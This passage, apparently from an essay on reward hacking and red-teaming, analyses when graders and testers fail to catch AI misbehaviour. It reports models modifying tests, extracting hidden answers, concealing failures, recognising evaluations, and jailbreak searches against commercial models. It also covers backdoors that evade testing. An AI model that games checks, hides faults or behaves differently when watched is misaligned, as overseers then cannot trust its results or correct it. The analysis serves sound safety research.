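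Now consider a programming agent that has to deal with a fault. An honest fix passes the visible test 70 per cent of the time, because the fault is difficult. Hiding the fault passes 95 per cent of the time, but users suffer the consequences. A failed test scores 0, a pass scores 1, and a pass that somebody exposes as hiding scores −1. The expected score for honesty is 0.70. For hiding, it is

0.95 × [(1 − *d*) × 1 + *d* × (−1)] = 0.95(1 − 2*d*).

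Honesty has the higher expected score when *d* exceeds about 0.13, because 0.95(1 − 2*d*) then falls below 0.70. This calculation doesn't include the size of the harm, so training discourages a hidden fault that wipes out a hospital's records no more than one that misaligns a button, unless somebody sets a different penalty for it.

A threshold of 13 per cent sounds easy to reach, and it is if examiners are good at recognising the problem. The amount of inspection needed is 0.13 divided by *r*:

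| Recognition rate (*r*) | Inspection rate (*q*) above which honesty scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 13 per cent |
| 0.50 | 26 per cent |
| 0.25 | 53 per cent |
| 0.10 | Impossible, even if examiners check every case |
| 0 | Impossible |

Heavier penalties help to some extent. If the penalty for exposure is 9 points instead of 1, the threshold for *d* drops to about 0.026, so an examiner who recognises one case in ten would need to check only about a quarter of cases. But heavier penalties also make false accusations more harmful. Even with the original penalty, if examiners wrongly expose 5 per cent of honest passes as hiding, the expected score for honesty falls to 0.63 and the threshold rises to about 0.17. When *r* is zero, the size of the penalty doesn't matter because nobody imposes it.

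The example also treats *r* as fixed, which is optimistic because an agent may have several ways to hide a fault. Suppose examiners check every case and recognise one method half the time but a subtler one only 5 per cent of the time. The expected score is 0 for the first method and 0.855 for the second. Training would then favour the subtler method over both the first method and the honest fix, and the average recognition rate would fall even though the examiners still recognised each method as often as before.

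The four routes affect the formula differently. A rule with no term for the harm detects none of it, even if it processes every case, so *r* is zero. A grader with a partial view also has a low *r*, but better evidence could raise it. If the harmful situation never occurs in training, there is nothing to inspect, so *q* is effectively zero for the cases that will matter later. The formula does not cover interference, because it assumes that a penalty reaches the training process once somebody has recognised the harm.

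### When a proxy cannot be hacked

It would be better to have a reward function that needed no policing. Skalse and colleagues asked when one could exist. Their definition concerns policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Write *J*₁(π) for the average true value of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) for its average proxy score. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

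*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Training that moves from policy π′ to policy π could raise the proxy score while making the true outcome worse. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Their main theorem is discouraging because it leaves only two kinds of unhackable proxy when an agent can choose from all policies, including ones that act partly at random. The proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training, or rank all policies exactly as the true value does.

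A proxy reward can rank every option correctly and still favour the worse agent. Suppose the company's agent can repair an incomplete record, flag it for a person, or delete it. These actions are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the company, and the proxy scores them 10, 2 and 0. An agent that repairs everything on 40 per cent of its shifts and deletes everything on the rest averages 4 in both true value and proxy score. An agent that always flags is worth more to the company, at 6, but scores only 2. Training could therefore move the agent from harmless flagging to deleting records on most shifts while its score rises.

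To remove this problem, the proxy would have to score flagging six-tenths of the way from deletion to repair, as the true value does. The same reasoning applies to any other behaviour, so the proxy must be a rescaled copy of the true value. This version of the argument assumes that the agent can pick a behaviour at random and stick with it for a whole shift. Skalse and colleagues also prove the result for agents that randomise separately at each step, using the fact that a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. They show that considering only policies that already score well, or only policies with almost no randomness, does not avoid the problem.

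An unhackable proxy is easier to find if the agent has a finite list of policies. In the cleaning example, suppose the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, and the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. A proxy that awards 1 for each room is then unhackable. But a small change in the owner's values can make the same proxy unsafe. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the first two rooms higher than cleaning the third alone (2 points against 1), while the owner prefers the third alone (3 against 2.5).

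Skalse and colleagues stated that for any finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, some useful proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that condition, which fails when the list has just two policies, such as repair and delete. Any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true value, and so is equivalent to it, or disagrees, and so is hackable. The corrected theorem requires that the policies do not all lie on a single line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation.

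The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to reach them. A hackable proxy may therefore give a developer little reason to worry. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not arrive at a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would undervalue one.

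*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. It starts from a reference policy, such as the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning, and considers only proxies correlated with the true value under that policy. According to the formal statement in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. The company's scores of 10, 2 and 0 would not be hackable under this definition, because the highest-scoring policy repairs every record, which is also the best policy.

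I would not read that as a reason to discard the strict definition.

Reinforcement learning often stops short of the highest-scoring policy, so Skalse and colleagues did not want to assume that it gets there. An agent that falls short might delete records on most shifts even though the proxy's ideal agent deletes none. They also describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, so agreement early in training is weak evidence of agreement later. In one earlier study of nine deliberately imperfect proxies, optimisation led to reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues advise developers to use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deployment.

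### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines how feedback given in good faith can produce a wrong reward. In its main example, an assistant installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. When the log contains no message about a package, the person does not know whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she rates a hidden failure above a visible one, and her preferences then train the assistant to hide failures.

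The general result follows from a short derivation. Let *J*(π) be the average true value of a policy, and *J*_obs(π) the average value that people would estimate from what they observe. People may overestimate some runs and underestimate others. Write *E*⁺(π) for the average overestimate and *E*⁻(π) for the average underestimate, both counted as positive numbers. Then

*J*_obs(π) = *J*(π) + *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π).

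Suppose policy *a* is truly best, policy *b* looks best, and neither is both. Moving from *a* to *b* raises *J*_obs and lowers *J*, so the difference *J*_obs − *J*, which equals *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, must grow. This requires *E*⁺ to rise, *E*⁻ to fall, or both.

If the overestimate, *E*⁺, rises, Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation. Suppose an honest repair is worth 6 to the company and reviewers also estimate it at 6, while a concealed deletion is worth −4 but reviewers estimate it at 8. Training on the reviewers' estimates favours the deletion, which raises apparent value by 2, lowers true value by 10 and increases the overestimate by 12. "Deceptive" refers here to the false belief the behaviour produces and the higher score that results, and the theorem makes no assumption about the agent's intentions.

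Overjustification occurs when *E*⁻, the average amount by which reviewers underestimate an agent's work, falls and the true value of the work falls too. Imagine that a quick, honest repair is worth 6, but suspicious reviewers estimate it at 3 because the log is short. If the agent writes a page of explanation for every record, its work might be worth only 4, since somebody has to read the pages, but reviewers correctly estimate it at 4. Training therefore favours the long explanations, and the company ends up worse off even though the reviewers' estimates are more accurate. Demanding ever longer reports from agents may not solve the problem.

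The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations and that developers can collect unlimited comparisons. It also assumes that people choose according to the expected value of what they believe happened, with some random error. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect real feedback to be at least as problematic. The problem disappears if people know exactly which policy they are judging and reason perfectly about its effects, but then their feedback would be unnecessary.

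Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what people can't see, using four small cases with a simulated person whose beliefs they knew exactly. Training that took the person's limited view into account reached the best policy in three cases, while ordinary training reached it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback still hadn't settled which policy was best. In the installation example, a successful installation looks identical whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal how the person values that difference.

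The person reading the log may inspect every run, so *q* is 1. Her recognition rate, *r*, is low because the evidence is missing, and a fuller log might raise it considerably even if her judgement stayed the same. The judge in Wei Dai's objection, however, could see everything and still fail to recognise a catastrophe. Developers who know only that *r* is low can't tell whether they need fuller logs or better judgement.

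### Training as an attacker on the reward model

A learned reward model can also recognise less of the harmful behaviour as another model is trained against it. FAR AI's 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, calls the model that acts in the world the main system and any model that helps to train or check it a helper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the helper is the reward model, and training rewards the main system partly for exploiting it. The adversary, in the essay's words, might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent), which adjusts a model's numbers in small steps.

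FAR AI argues that even a very good reward model can have errors worth exploiting, and its main evidence comes from Go. Its researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go is a demanding test because Go programs are built to resist opponents. However, reward models differ from Go programs in several ways, and a language model's training is less narrowly directed at finding weaknesses than the training of FAR AI's opponent was.

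The essay rates the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where a model is trained to match examples and isn't rewarded for a grader's approval. Tools that developers use only to audit a model also rate low to medium, but the risk grows if developers use the results to decide which training runs to abandon. The essay acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. It also considers having people keep correcting the reward model during training. This helps, but the main system may find errors faster than people can correct them, or it may learn to mislead the people as well.

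In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a model they had trained to exploit systematic biases in reward models and conceal that it did so. They then reproduced it with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. In tests unlike its training data, the Llama model still behaved in ways that reward models overrate, which suggests it had learned something more general than a set of specific exploits. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a reward model's errors, but because the researchers produced this behaviour on purpose, it gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect.

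Much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a neural network, checks whether an answer is correct. These programs have bugs and omissions that differ from a neural network's blind spots, but a model can learn to exploit them during training too.

### Cheating on tests

METR, a nonprofit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tests agents on programming and research tasks. *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) passes on METR's finding that the newest models were trying to raise their scores in increasingly sophisticated ways, often successfully. Some modified the tests or the scoring code. Others got access to an existing answer that the grader used to check their work. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make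 the tasks resistant to cheating, so the models were using loopholes that this testing had missed.

A year later, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated often enough to spoil the measurement. A 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an agent completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

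The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. Counting the attempts as successes instead of failures makes the estimate at least 24 times as long, and a training process that scored them as successes would have rewarded every one. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

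METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it understood the review to concern confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI also reports that the GPT-5.6 models go beyond what users intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates remained low. The two findings are compatible, since METR's tasks give models a score to aim for and METR notes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats.

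METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because more serious tendencies would probably have been detectable too. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. A lower observed rate doesn't necessarily mean less cheating. If a model cheats in a share *h* of its runs and testers recognise a share *d* of those cases, they observe cheating in a share *h* × *d* of runs. If the observed rate drops from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the model may be cheating a tenth as often, or it may be cheating just as often in ways that testers are a tenth as likely to recognise. Testers can't tell which from the observed rate alone.

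*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities for reward hacking in test environments so that a program can detect whenever an agent takes one. This makes detection close to certain for the planted loopholes, an advance over reading transcripts afterwards. The method cannot measure how often agents' use of loopholes is detected when nobody thought to plant them.

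In tests that offer such opportunities, cheating is widespread, but rates vary greatly between models. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming, where a model could score highly through unintended actions. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings, with Grok 4 having the highest rates and Claude models the lowest. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios. On the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, rates ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok.

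Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases on Gray Swan's test and 11 per cent on CheatBench, so these percentages depend on which temptations the testers chose, and they don't measure how often a model cheats in ordinary work. The large differences between models on the same test are more informative, because they suggest that training a capable model doesn't inevitably produce heavy reward hacking. However, a low score could also reflect skill at avoiding the kinds of cheating that the test detects. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency to cheat.

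### Habits and score-seeking

A model that cheats on tests may have learned separate tricks, or it may have learned a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this general tendency reward-seeking or score-seeking. Patching a loophole removes a trick, but a score-seeking model would look for whatever the patched grader still rewards.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a way to tell them apart. They train a model further on synthetic documents that describe what its grader favours and what another authority favours, such as its users or the law. They then measure whether the model's behaviour shifts towards what the grader favours when the two conflict. They repeat this with versions of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, to see whether the tendency grows.

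In the model studied, an earlier version was far less sensitive to the grader's preferences than the later one. Apollo Research also reports a test of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. After researchers trained it to hack rewards, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 per cent. This supports the method, because a model trained to chase rewards ought to score higher on a measure of reward-seeking. The unmodified model's 33 per cent is harder to interpret, since a model might follow its grader's preferences innocently, taking them as evidence of what people want.

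*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar change in a simpler setting. As reinforcement learning to improve a model's capabilities went on, the model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward when they conflicted with direct instructions. The researchers first thought the model was trying to work out whether its alignment was being tested, but its reasoning did not seem to focus especially on that question.

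*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the Apollo and OpenAI experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It did not find the tendency to favour the grader. This was one person's course project, and failing to reproduce an effect in a different model does not refute the original finding. But the result counts against the idea that rewarding correct answers is enough on its own to produce a score-seeker. It is still unclear which features of OpenAI's training made the difference.

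## What red-teaming can and cannot rule out

Developers may not know whether training has taught a model to chase its score, but they can still test the finished model. Security specialists usually do this by red-teaming, in which people and programs search for inputs or situations that make the system fail, and developers then fix the failures found. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The system may be sound, the searchers may have looked in the wrong places, or they may have seen a failure and mistaken it for good work.

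### From threat model to retest

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that FAR AI ran in July 2026 against four leading models. The attacker in this exercise wants help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The models normally refuse such requests, so the attacker needs a jailbreak, any technique that gets past the refusal. The researchers tested only fixed methods, drawn mostly from public sources, and left attackers who adapt to a model's responses for a later edition.

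The search started from 67 components that combine into more than 100 million variants. That was too many to run, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced red-teamer choose another 500. They tried each variant on a handful of harmful requests and tested only the promising ones on larger sets. They called a variant a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one of five domains.

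Three automated evaluators then scored each answer for compliance, relevance, and how much it contained from a prepared list of harmful content. An answer counted as a failure only if it passed all three thresholds. The researchers checked these verdicts against human labels on 600 answers. The evaluators had wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless answers and missed 23.6 per cent of the real failures, which gives a recognition rate, *r*, of about 0.76 overall, but only about 0.67 in biology. The human labels were not entirely reliable either, since reviewers reversed 18 of them after a blind second look at the 84 answers on which people and evaluators disagreed.

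For the repair stage, Timm and colleagues gave the developers an unredacted report before publication. They recommended several independent layers of protection, such as separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, so that one layer can stop what another misses.

A retest needs new attempts as well as the old ones, because a repair may cover only the examples that prompted it. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5. In biology, ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for the older model and none were for the newer one, but in the other four domains the newer model had as many or more. The comparison doesn't show whether the developer changed anything in response to such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more deliberate procedure, in which OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds and took half the prompts in its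 fixed tests from an attacking model whose output it had kept out of training.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the company with the missing records tests its repaired agent on *n* tasks, chosen at random from the work the agent will do, and sees no failures. If the agent fails on a share *p* of tasks, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 0.05:

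(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the agent would fail 30,000 times in 100 million tasks. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million tasks would take 300 million tests without a failure.

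All this assumes a perfect judge. If the judge recognises only a share *r* of failures, a test exposes a failure with probability *p* × *r*, and the bound becomes 3/(*nr*). For 10,000 clean tests:

| Recognition rate (*r*) | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures allowed in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 per cent | 30,000 |
| 0.76, as for FAR AI's evaluators | 0.039 per cent | 39,000 |
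| 0.1 | 0.3 per cent | 300,000 |
| 0 | None | Any number |

FAR AI's evaluators lose little by this measure. But with the reviewer who approves every tidy table, no number of clean tests would provide evidence about hidden deletions. Improving the judge is often a better use of effort than running more tests. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 tightens the bound as much as running five times as many tests.

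The bound also depends on the tests resembling actual use. If the company tests the agent on one branch's records, then uses it at another with older, messier ones, 10,000 clean results give little evidence about how it will behave there. Using a single value of *r* is also a simplification, because the failures hardest to recognise may also be the most harmful.

Timm and colleagues apply the rule of three to the models in which they found no universal jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random variants works, up to 0.3 per cent of such variants might still work, or 300,000 in a space of 100 million, assuming the sample represents the space. They convert this bound into a cost, estimating with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

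### Searching where failures are likely

Random testing without jailbreaks can make two very different systems look the same. Timm and colleagues sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, without any jailbreak. Each model complied with only one of the 360. These results alone would give a developer no reason to prefer either model's protections.

Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random variants and 231 of the expert's 500 were universal jailbreaks. Neither set contained any that were universal against GPT-5.6 Sol. A variant the expert chose was about 26 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 12 times as likely against Grok 4.5. These two models did badly in much the same domains under both kinds of search, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

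Directed search gives no statistical bound on how often a system fails. Nobody can infer from the 231 successes how often ordinary users will meet a failure, because ordinary users don't choose their requests the way the expert did. A search that optimises for failures can also turn up cases too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones because it explored the wrong kind of input. To learn how often a system will fail, as well as whether it can, a developer also needs random tests.

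### Forecasting failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from random tests. A language model's answer to the same query varies from run to run, so a query that looks harmless once may produce a harmful answer one time in a thousand. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output, which lets them compare how risky the queries are even if none produced a harmful answer in the random tests.

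The most dangerous queries account for much of the risk. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues transform it into a score,

ψ(*n*) = −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)),

and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. Under fairly general conditions, the score rises along a nearly straight line as ln *n* increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

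Suppose a test of 1,000 queries supplies the first two rows below. −ln *Q* halves between them, and if the trend follows a straight line, it halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The numbers are invented, but Jones and colleagues use the same calculation.

| Queries (*n*) | −ln *Q*(*n*) | Elicitation probability, *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
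| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 | Forecast |

In this example, a tester who took one answer per query would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet 100,000 queries are forecast to include one that produces the harmful answer about one in seven times it is asked.

Risk can also accumulate over many queries, even if none is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 per cent.

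Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all their settings for this task. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. This happened 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the most extreme.

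They also forecast misaligned actions without an attacker. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, covering different fields and personalities, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer sought power, avoided shutdown or moved the model's weights elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no instructions in the test set made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller where a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

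Forecasts can help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right in 63 per cent of 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the option that won more often. They were right in 79 per cent of the settings where the choice changed the result by more than a factor of a hundred.

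The method still assumes that tests and use come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. It also needs a program that can recognise the behaviour, such as one that looks for a keyword or a chosen option. The company could forecast how often its agent will delete records, since a program can count deletions, but it could not forecast a harm that nobody had thought to write a check for.

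### Triggers that no tester can feasibly find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest firm hired to train a bank's loan-approval program could keep a secret way to change its decisions. Anyone with the firm's key could alter an application very slightly and get whichever decision they wanted. Without the key, no efficient procedure that submits applications and looks at the decisions would find even one application that the program decides differently from an honestly trained one.

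The proof relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that others can check the mark but not forge it. It assumes that forgery is infeasible for anyone with realistic computing power, which cryptographers widely believe about the schemes in use but nobody has proved. The result resembles the password example from the 2016 debate but is stronger, because a tester who obtained several altered applications still couldn't produce a new one.

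Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that, for two fairly simple learning methods, even a complete description of the trained model does not reveal the trigger. The proof for one method assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors is a hard mathematical problem, and the proof for the other assumes that Sparse PCA is. Both problems involve finding faint structure in data that looks random. These proofs do not cover how developers train large language models.

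The rule of three still holds. If the bank runs 10,000 genuine applications without a problem, it can correctly conclude that ordinary applicants rarely set off the trigger, but this offers no protection against whoever holds the key.

The result applies less directly to alignment because someone has to plant the trigger on purpose, and it gives no reason to think that reinforcement learning creates undetectable triggers by accident. But it does rule out a general promise that enough testing will certify any model, whoever trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, as one alternative, verifying the training process itself, including the source of its random numbers. They expect this to be much harder when the outside firm supplies expertise as well as computing power.

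### Models that recognise the test

Even when a red team draws its tasks from real use, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it takes the situation for a simulation without consequences. It could also deliberately underperform. Red-teaming can therefore underestimate or overestimate how harmful the model would be in real use, although developers worry most about underestimating it.

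In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. They showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions designed to reveal whether it took each record for a test. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

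Earlier measurements point the same way. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and others in which scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the records and questions differ. Such details matter, since Li and colleagues found that which model had produced a record of real use accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their results. They also measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether a model considers this unprompted and then acts on it.

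Some models mention unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. These remarks give only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in its experiments represent the distinction internally.

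Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested limited what an outside evaluation could establish. *igor ivanov's shortform* quotes the system card on preliminary tests by Apollo Research, which found no egregious misalignment. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic then suppressed one internal signal of test awareness, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. This increase suggests more strongly than the model's remarks do that test awareness affected its behaviour, although interfering with a model's internals may also change its behaviour for other reasons.

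The effect on a clean result can be severe. Let *a* be the share of tests in which a model that would otherwise fail recognises the test and behaves well. The failure rate in testing is then *p*(1 − *a*), and the bound becomes

3/[*nr*(1 − *a*)].

With 10,000 clean tests, *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.8, the bound is 1.5 per cent, which allows 1.5 million failures in 100 million uses. There is no published measurement of *a*, and neither Li and colleagues' scores nor Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent can replace it. Six days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to say that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

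### Defences that passed weaker tests

Red-teaming has a long record in the neighbouring field of adversarial machine learning, and that record gives reason to doubt clean results. Nicholas Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* reviews about ten years of attempts to stop tiny changes to an image from fooling programs that classify pictures. Researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers and made very limited progress. Carlini illustrates how poor the testing was with a defence published at a leading security conference. The program classified 92 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy appeared to hold up under attack. When Carlini changed one character in the test code, its accuracy under attack fell to 5 per cent.

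Carlini expects language models to be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. An image label is either right or wrong, and a program can search efficiently for wrong ones. Nobody has an equally clear formula for whether an answer gives useful help with a bomb. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

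*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one. These attackers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. In a competition with over 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

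The original evaluations may have counted accurately, but they measured how well a defence handled a particular collection of attacks, and real attackers can use others. The results from Nasr and colleagues show that stopping nearly all old attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop a new attacker. The researchers gave their attackers large computing budgets and studied each defence in isolation, so a product with several layers of protection might not fail as often.

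OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests that partly account for this. In one, attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget. An average rate can make a model look much safer than this kind of test does. On OpenAI's automated tests for instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attempts, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor, which cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 18. But if attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would still have about a 19 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

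### What an empty search is worth

Despite these limits, red-teaming finds real faults that ordinary testing misses, such as the hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and developers can repair a fault they know about. Carlini argues that a failed search is also useful, because if a capable adversary tries to cause a failure and cannot, chance alone is unlikely to cause it. He applies this to models that happen to learn deception as well as to attacks. The inference is sound for failures the adversary could find. It is weaker for failures that depend on something only the system has, such as a planted key, and for failures the adversary would not recognise as successes.

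A search that finds nothing should reassure a developer more if it was likely to find the fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain fault exists. If a search that would detect the fault 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, that chance drops to about 17 per cent. If the search would detect it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance drops only to about 47 per cent.

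FAR AI's toolkit found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success against the first two models makes it unlikely that the toolkit was too weak to find anything. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the lower bound for the two stronger models was more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that this is "not a certificate of safety", and that the costs assume an attacker who has FAR AI's tools. The ranking of the models did not change when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the costs.

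The leaderboard measures resistance to human misuse, and Timm and colleagues exclude other kinds of failure from its scope. It measures misuse well partly because the harm is visible in the request. Experts reviewed half the requests beforehand, and the researchers listed what a harmful answer would contain, so evaluators only had to compare the answers with those lists. The results also reflect the whole product, including its filters, more than the model's own inclinations. When the researchers sent their plain requests to Claude Fable 5, the service blocked all of them before the model generated an answer.

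The company's agent, by contrast, causes harm while carrying out an innocent request. A red team would probably have to think of checking for deleted records first, but it could then expose the problem in an afternoon by putting incomplete records in a test database and comparing the database before and after the agent runs.

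## Auditing a trained model for hidden objectives

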